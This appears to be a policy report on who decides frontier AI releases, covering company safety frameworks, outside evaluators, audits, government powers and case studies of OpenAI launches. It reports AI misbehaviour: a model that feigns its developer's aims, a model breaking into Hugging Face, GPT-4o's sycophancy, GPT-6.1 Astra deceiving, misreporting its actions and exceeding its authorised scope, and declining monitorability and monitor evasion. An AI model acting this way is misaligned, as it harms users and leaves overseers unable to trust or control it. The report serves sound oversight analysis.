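A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. Engineers use them in nuclear power and aviation. Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that AI developers typically make in one: that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The first argument gets weaker as models improve. A company that had relied on it for years would have to switch to one of the others at about the time a mistake would do the most harm.

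*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. If a rule requires this explanation before they proceed, delay becomes the default, as it would under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, and an inconclusive test no longer helps those who want to go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which draws on the older use of safety cases in safety-critical industries, works through an example with two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. A safety argument is much harder to make for the second hazard, for the same reason that good behaviour in a honeypot is weak evidence of safety.

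OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" rather than a requirement, and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. In September, OpenAI had a stated principle and early guidelines, but not yet a rule naming a person who could refuse to let a run continue.

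OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), in place by November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Staff now need a review before they use a new model for practical work, which fills a gap in the release-centred rules. The review's authority is less clear. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. The 2025 framework was firmer about the group's role and made it responsible for reviewing each deployment in scope.

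OpenAI has also built one of these conditions into its software. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central system that must authorize a model before it produces any output. Every task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification, and if the system breaks down, it blocks all requests until it recovers. This is fully a default action, because no executive has to invoke it. How well it checks the company still depends on who approves the justifications and how often they reject them.

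InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. Companies would have to prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would rest mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI computes its own figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits, so nobody yet has authority to act when a model reaches one.

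### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier safety policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A comprehensive rewrite, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

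The cost-loss rule gives the best argument for such a condition. In the earlier example, a delay that costs 10 and avoids a loss of 100 is worthwhile when the chance of a flaw is above 10%. Suppose a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, which would cause 80 of that 100 whatever Anthropic did. A pause then avoids only 20, and the threshold rises to 50%. A company well ahead of its rivals avoids nearly the whole loss by pausing. On this reasoning, the old pledge committed Anthropic to pausing in the situation where a pause would do the least good.

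But every company close to its rivals can make the same calculation, and each then becomes the others' reason not to pause. The total loss is as large as before, and nobody acts on the warning. Evaluations can help to answer a question about the model, but the condition turns it into a question about competitors that they can't help to answer. Somebody at Anthropic, who has an interest in the answer, has to judge how big the company's lead is and whether it is "significant", with incomplete knowledge of what rivals have built.

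OpenAI's framework has a milder version of this clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are demanding, and the public acknowledgement would let outsiders see when the clause is used. The comparison with the other developer is the weak point, because the least careful developer sets the minimum and exceeding it may not require much. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across companies over time.

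Anthropic's new policy relies on published plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports. For example, Anthropic says it will check a representative sample of the data it uses to train its production models for serious conflicts with Claude's Constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, and describe the checking process in its Risk Reports. Readers could later see whether the description appeared, and it would be informative, but a duty to report doesn't require anyone to stop a release or shut down a model.

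According to InfoCom, after dropping the pledge, Anthropic had decided by December 2026 to delay the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. A company can evidently delay without a rule that requires it to, but the old pledge offered some basis for predicting when it would.

### Microsoft's executive officers

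Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which shares its title with OpenAI's later legal document, has executive officers or their delegates decide whether to approve a model for deployment. Staff send the officers their assessments of the model before and after safeguards, with a recommendation to deploy. The recommendation must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely.

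Microsoft's executives approve or refuse a case for deployment that someone else must write and put their name to, whereas OpenAI's executives can act without hearing from their advisers at all. If no one is willing to write the case, Microsoft's executives have nothing to approve, so on paper the company's rule slightly favours delay.

Microsoft's version also puts the model's benefits in the same document as its risks. This openly reflects how companies make such decisions and requires someone to state the trade-off. But it also gives an executive who wants to launch an accepted way to justify overriding a bad test result, because estimates of commercial and social benefit are easier to skew than a failure rate. The rule also lets delegates decide, which leaves unclear whether a senior officer or a product manager acting for her will make the decision.

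### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI checked the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They published a score, supporting quotations and suggested improvements for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Governance includes decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

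Scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A hypothetical company that matched the top scorer on each criterion would have scored 54%.

| Group of criteria | Median score | Best practice among peers |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

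Governance has by far the widest gap of any group. Analysing the risks of a new technology may need methods that don't exist yet, but a company can say who decides by copying another company's wording. The study suggests a similar explanation, that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries. A median of 20% is therefore harder to excuse for governance than for the other groups.

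The researchers found it unclear who has the final say or a veto over decisions. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and it scored 75%. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% each for mentioning a related role, and the other eight companies scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and without a stated tolerance, a decision-maker can call almost any result acceptable.

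The totals depend on how the researchers weighted the criteria. Averaging the four groups' ceilings equally gives the 54% ceiling, so governance appears to count for about a quarter of the total, and decision-making is one of six parts of governance. A company could probably leave its final decision-maker unnamed and lose just a few points, so the overall ranking is a poor guide to which company has the clearest rules on release.

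The study has other limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. They checked for the presence of commitments, not their quality, and the scoring was partly subjective. Their ideal comes from an earlier framework that one of them helped write, and a company might reasonably organise its decisions differently from a nuclear operator. The finding about unclear veto rights is more reliable than the percentages, because anyone can check whether a framework names the person who decides.

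### Should executives have the last word?

The tests are uncertain, which is a strong reason to leave the decision to a person instead of a score. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI, and report that emerging practices often depart from established risk management or may even undermine it. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities. When tests are this uncertain, a rule that ties the launch rigidly to a score can do worse than ignoring the test, as with the 50% false-alarm rate in the worked example.

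Delaying a release can also create risks. A model that finds software flaws could help criminals exploit them and help defenders repair them, and OpenAI expects that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. The Safety Advisory Group assesses a few categories of severe harm. Somebody else has to weigh those harms against what people lose from a delay, and a chief executive can at least see both.

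A single decision-maker is also easier to hold accountable, because the board, the courts and the public know whom to question. A committee with a veto can spread the blame so widely that no member feels responsible for a bad launch or a needless delay.

But the person deciding also has a commercial interest. An executive whose company bears a fifth of the loss from a flawed model will rationally accept risks that society wouldn't. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused OpenAI of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. No court has yet upheld this allegation, but OpenAI itself has said that its pause hurt its competitive position and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It wants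 common standards partly so that more careful companies don't fall behind, and so concedes that competition discourages caution.

Executives can also change the thresholds. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews amendments to the *Preparedness Framework* and sends its recommendation to the chief executive, as it does with any other recommendation. The chief executive can therefore change a threshold that he may find inconvenient. Some changes are necessary because rules become obsolete. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's view that a framework dating mostly from 2023 no longer fits the systems it is building. But Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had become weaker without a clear justification, and they point out that without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is updating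 its rules or weakening them. OpenAI's legal framework does require a public log with reasons, but the company has until 30 days after a change to publish it, so it could launch a model before then.

Most arguments for letting executives decide support human judgment in general, not a chief executive's in particular. A board member or a risk officer whose pay doesn't depend on the launch could also weigh uncertain tests and competing harms. The argument most specific to executives is that they can be held accountable, which requires a record of what they knew and why they went ahead. OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where it considers them necessary, but it does not separately require executives to explain why they rejected their advisers' recommendation.

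### Rules on paper and rules in use

Documents like these can show that a company has left a decision unassigned, but not that it follows the rules it has. OpenAI's 2026 record includes several things that nobody could have learned from its framework. The 2025 text lists monitoring of a model's actions among the possible safeguards against a misaligned model, yet no monitoring was running on one of OpenAI's models when it broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. It's even uncertain who has been running the tests, and the framework's text can't settle the question. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

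Promises made outside the frameworks raise the same problem. In September Altman pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November but argued that they fell short of that pledge. He could compare them only because both the pledge and the terms of the agreements were public.

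Outsiders can't compare most of OpenAI's internal decisions with the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. A researcher would need both the recommendations and the decisions that followed to measure how often executives reject the group's advice, and OpenAI does not commit in its framework to publishing the recommendations. The public gets test results and OpenAI's reasoning for major deployments. Employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information.

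## What governments and outside evaluators can and cannot stop

Executives deciding on a release can also hear from testers outside the company. No law in Britain or the United States requires a company to get the testers' approval before releasing a model. The European Commission can take a model off the market, but it doesn't approve models in advance either.

| Body or measure | What it sees | When | Power to delay or block | Models used only inside a company |
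|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers agree to share | Often shortly before release | None; it advises | Only if the developer agrees |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models that developers agree to share | Before and after release | None; it advises | Only if the developer agrees |
| Illinois SB 315 | A large developer's safety practices, through an outside auditor | At the audit, whenever the releases fall | None; the auditor reports | As far as the developer's own safety rules cover them |
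| California AB 1405 | Whatever the particular audit covers | At the audit | None; it concerns the auditors | Depends on the audit |
| European Commission | Documents, and the model itself if the Commission opens an evaluation | Mainly once the model is on the EU market | Can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Mostly not |

### Tests that companies agree to

CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, announced agreements on 5 May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). It had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Its staff try to get around models' safeguards, and CAISI reports that its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched.

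Evaluators who can only advise can therefore improve a product. But a patch usually takes a company little work, and a company that fixes a flaw on request might still refuse to postpone a launch. A better test of CAISI's influence would be a flaw that no quick patch could fix.

In June the president ordered a voluntary process for the government to review AI models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). In *Check Before Launch* (2026), Sexton objects that developers can leave it at any time and that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic testing.

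The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent and has to fit into their launch schedules. The institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that with more time, evaluators can design tests for each model, and debug and repeat them. With only a few days, they are more likely to miss a dangerous ability, and the company can then launch the model with a clean result from a respected institute.

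The same paper divides access into three levels:

- At the first, evaluators can only put questions to the model and read its output, with minimal information about how the developer built and tested it.
- At the second, they also see some of the model's internal workings and get substantial information.
- At the third, they have full access, can retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, and get comprehensive information.

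Charnock and colleagues suggest the first level of access for minor updates and the third for cases such as a deployment decision that depends on the result. But outside evaluators often get only the first. If a government gave them a veto but no additional access, release decisions would depend on the least informative kind of test.

### Audits, recalls and an emergency order

Two state measures rely on audits, which can expose a broken promise, but neither lets an auditor block a model's release. Illinois's SB 315 has independent auditors check large developers' safety practices. California's AB 1405 would have auditors enrol with the state and follow reporting rules. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed an annual audit similar to the Illinois one, in a blueprint for a federal law that would build on SB 315. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that such an audit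 checks a company against its own framework, and that the company hires and pays the auditor. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass every year.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

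Under the EU AI Act, a model stays on sale until the European Commission has found a problem and gathered evidence. A recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. The Act applies mainly to models that developers place on the EU market, so it mostly doesn't cover a model that a Californian company keeps for its own researchers.

The US government has also stopped a model, though its evaluators didn't make the decision. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that in effect suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Sexton reports that another company had found a way around Fable's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed.

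An outsider can halt a leading American model within days, based on a phone call. Sexton considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similarly capable, but doubts that the government would have treated it the same way, because Anthropic had fallen out with the administration. He bases the similarity on an article comparing how well the two models write code, which doesn't establish that they were equally dangerous. But he is right that nobody outside the government could tell whether the order was a response to the risk or to the company.

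### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* lists its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator are each to check whether this monitoring works, and an independent board committee is to oversee the reports from both.

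The accord covers training, so on paper it applies even to models that are never released to the public. It directs audit reports to the company's board, which can stop a launch, but it sets no threshold at which the board must act and no default if the board does nothing, and it gives the auditor no veto. The accord is voluntary, with no penalties or supervising agency, and it doesn't specify who the auditors are or what they must test.

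Officials and companies added deadlines on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. So far, the deadlines cover only setting up these bodies and standards, not decisions about models.

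### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside staff who work inside a company and see models long before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, and evaluators can't learn about those procedures by questioning a finished model.

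Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to give METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so that it could assess the risk from misaligned agents working inside the companies. In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised evaluators broader access, roughly what employees have.

Anthropic has done the most to carry this out. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing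 the hidden text. These terms protect METR's right to publish but give it no power over Anthropic's releases.

Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans a middle tier of evaluators, who would see more than SecureBio does and could publish without approval, subject to redactions.

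Making evaluators independent is harder than giving them access. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate. But the first embedded evaluator it named was Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a standard Accenture wouldn't meet. METR, a nonprofit, is a better test of whether embedded evaluation can produce unwelcome findings.

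OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the research group's six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. ITPro reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

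This access starts earlier than a pre-release test, but critics think it is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them and isn't on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

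Requiring employees to get management's permission to speak is a serious weakness, because someone who thinks management is ignoring a test result has good reason not to ask. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can discount a reassuring report if the evaluators couldn't check something important.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Both companies still choose their evaluators.

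OpenAI says its pilot supports its commitments under the accord, and thezvi finds this plausible. The accord requires so little that a pilot with no power over releases can satisfy it. Neither company has announced terms that oblige it to delay or restrict a model because of an embedded evaluator's findings. The evaluators' leverage comes from publishing what they find, which works only if customers, legislators or the company's board react.

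### How much an auditor could conclude

Reports from evaluators with different levels of access can look alike. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

| Level | Feasible now? | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Yes; it matches the best current practice | Mainly whether a particular system has the claimed properties, assuming the company's information is accurate |
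| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | Whether the company as a whole manages its risks, with less reliance on its own statements |
| AAL-3 | Not yet | The same across more of the company, taking fewer assumptions for granted, though deception remains possible |
| AAL-4 | Not yet | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything material |

Even the best audits available now can't rule out that a company has misled the auditor about something important, which is a reason for caution about treating a clean audit as permission to launch. Deception is less of a concern when an audit's findings are bad, because a company has little reason to make its model look more dangerous than it is.

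The proposal by Brundage and colleagues covers models that a company uses only internally, as well as how the company makes safety decisions. An auditor could therefore check whether executives received a test result before a launch. Brundage and colleagues want unredacted reports to go to boards, executives and in some cases regulators. They also want a finding to lapse automatically when its main assumptions stop holding, because an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

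None of the levels gives the auditor a veto. The paper looks to other sources of consequences, such as government purchasing rules that require an audit. A developer would then need an audit to win public contracts, though it could still release a model to everyone else. The paper also proposes a body to audit the auditors, which could revoke their accreditation, and standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

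### Mandatory tests with and without a veto

OpenAI's June blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has the expertise and capacity. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and how it responded to them. If CAISI missed the deadline set by law, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

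This comes close to a recommendation that executives can refuse only with public written reasons, provided CAISI finishes on time. If CAISI is late, executives have no recommendation to refuse. Khan observes that the rule therefore constrains them least when the agency is most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

The earlier worked example can show how much the default matters. In it, an untested release has an expected loss of 5, a delay has a loss of 10, and following a good test cuts the expected loss to 2.35. Suppose the evaluator misses its deadline for four models in ten, and developers follow every result they get.

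| If the evaluator misses the deadline | Average loss per model |
|---|---|
| The developer releases the model | 3.41 |
| The law imposes the full delay | 5.41 |
| The evaluator gets an extension that costs 2, and finishes | 3.15 |

With these numbers, OpenAI's default is better than a full delay, and Khan's extension is better than both. The extension is the better choice as long as the loss from waiting is less than 2.65, the value of the test. If a flawed release causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, releasing an untested model has an expected loss of 50, and OpenAI's default becomes by far the worst of the three. The larger figure is more appropriate for catastrophic risks, which the blueprint targets.

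Anthropic published a different proposal eight days after OpenAI's. Khan describes it as a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails. Sexton also wants a compulsory safety review before release, and a ban on releasing any model that fails. An unfinished review would therefore keep a model off the market. He would let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model before the public, and would make decisions to block a model temporary and, where possible, reversible.

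The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, falls between these designs. Private auditors licensed by the government would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if they found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development, so the warning would reach someone with the power to act. But as Sexton points out, nobody has to decide before a launch whether the model should go ahead, so again the model is released by default if nobody raises an alarm.

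### Objections to a veto

Evaluators may lack the staff to review every model in time, in which case requiring their approval would delay safe models. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year. Khan thinks that even with about that much, CAISI would struggle to match industry salaries and set up classified computing. But she counts only about five frontier developers, few enough for the government to assess directly, though new versions and internal deployments could add to the work. More funding can solve much of this problem. Companies have a reason to lobby for the agency's budget if they must wait for its approval, but a reason not to if they can release models when its review is late.

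Capture is harder to fix because most of the people best able to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. OpenAI's blueprint would also have CAISI develop its methods with those companies. Khan's remedies include cooling-off periods, published methods and leaving the final wording of standards to the public body. Private auditors raise a similar problem because the companies they audit pay them, and Sexton warns that they could become rubber stamps. Capture would also weaken an advisory body, but it may do more harm under an approval rule because customers and courts could take official approval as proof that a model is safe.

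Critics who complain about delay often compare AI reviews with drug regulation, where approval can take years. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that innovation would "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley", as Carvao reports. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said reviews should take "a few days or a few weeks". Charnock and colleagues put the longest current outside evaluations at more than 20 working days, so a thorough review may not take much longer than Krishna's limit. A fixed deadline with one extension would address most of this complaint.

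A government could also use a veto for political ends. Sexton replies that the White House already has one in practice, as the Fable 5 order showed, and that a statute would at least require evidence and equal treatment. That is persuasive only if the statute also limits the emergency powers the government used against Fable 5, because otherwise companies would face both a formal veto and an informal one.

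The most difficult objection to giving evaluators a veto is that their tests aren't good enough. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI systems' progress in improving themselves, and that even tests for cyber and biological capabilities lack agreed methods. A veto tied to a poor test can be worse than no test, and more funding won't produce a valid test by a given date. Khan answers that the alternatives also fail for the worst risks, because neither disclosure nor a lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. This is a good reason to have a hard stop, but it doesn't show that an evaluator would know when to use it. A legislature could start with the hazards for which tests predict harm best and add others as the methods improve.

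A veto over public release would also not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing. Of the American proposals, the FRONTIER Act addresses this problem most directly, since the Secretary's emergency order could apply to a model in development. The order would work only if an auditor were watching the model at the time.

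## AI releases where test results and the decision can be compared

For a few releases, OpenAI has disclosed enough about both the test results and the decision for outsiders to compare them. These comparisons can show what happens when a bad result arrives shortly before a launch, which a company's written rules and a regulator's powers cannot. In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to its model GPT-4o despite its own testers' doubts, and withdrew it within days. In September 2026, it restricted the release of one model because of a cyber evaluation and shelved another because of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

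### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Late on Sunday 27 April, staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

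OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a much fuller account. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding responses that score well on several signals. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

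Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the new version behaved.

| Evidence | What it showed | Effect on the launch decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of tasks | Results were generally good, including on behaviour | Favoured launch |
| An A/B test, which compares versions by how a small number of users respond | Users seemed to like the new version | OpenAI's stated reason for launching |
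| Expert testers who talk to the model at length | Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off | Considered and outweighed |

OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a launch, but these mostly concerned malicious users. It used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop releases. No test in the launch process measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the launch process didn't yet include their work.

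The failure was therefore partly due to tests that did not cover the problem. But the people making the decision did know about the testers' unease. OpenAI recalls considering whether to withhold the update based only on the testers' "subjective flags", when the other results were positive. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. The blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was using the automated test and A/B test results to overrule the testers.

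The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up responses, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on such responses. A model trained to get approval will tend to get it in a test, whether its answers are good or merely flattering. Of the three sources, only the testers didn't depend on users' approval or on a fixed set of questions.

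It's harder to say whether OpenAI should have known better at the time. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it hasn't said how often testers felt that an earlier one was off. The rarer such comments were, the more informative this one was. But OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it would probably have lost little by testing for another week. Under the cost-loss rule, such a delay is worthwhile even when the chance of a serious flaw is small.

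Afterwards OpenAI added tests for flattery to its launch process and promised to approve each model's behaviour explicitly. Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems would become grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. OpenAI also planned to give expert testers' findings more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. On paper, a tester's doubt could now be a reason to block a launch. But OpenAI didn't specify how strong the doubt must be or who would judge it, so decision-makers could still find "slightly off" too vague to act on.

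### A cyber evaluation that restricted GPT-6 Astra

Evaluations over a few days showed that OpenAI's Astra, then unreleased, was much better than earlier models at coding and cybersecurity. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In response, it paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and expanded its testing, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports.

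OpenAI tightened controls on Astra because its tests couldn't rule out the capabilities described in the Critical threshold, although it hadn't yet established that Astra had them. By contrast, an unclear warning about GPT-4o had not been enough to delay that launch.

Further testing resolved the doubt. In expert-led trials, Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a web browser and an operating system's kernel, or core, and built working exploits for them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September and began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, with much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

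OpenAI released Astra with limits on its most powerful cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that when the safeguards flag an action, ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may ask the user to review it. If the flagged task comes from another company's software through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops.

These limits on access are better evidence of the evaluation's influence than the four-week delay is, since OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in and would have spent some of that time preparing the launch anyway. The limits closely match what the evaluation measured, and OpenAI probably wouldn't have restricted those functions if the results had been reassuring.

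InfoQ reports another bad result, a substantial decline in monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can spot misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, devotes a long chapter to the subject, including tests of whether Astra can evade monitors and an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's framework has no threshold for monitorability, so the decline didn't trigger a rule like the one for cyber capability, and its effect was less obvious. A less monitorable model is harder to control after release, so the decline affects how far to trust the safeguards that OpenAI added because of the cyber result.

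### Alignment tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model deceived people more than its predecessor did and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking with the user. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its actions.

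Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra completed complex tasks more reliably than its predecessor and was less likely to stop before finishing. This improvement may be related to the problem. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, explained in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that developers train agents to be persistent, and that persistent agents may get round obstacles in undesirable ways. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

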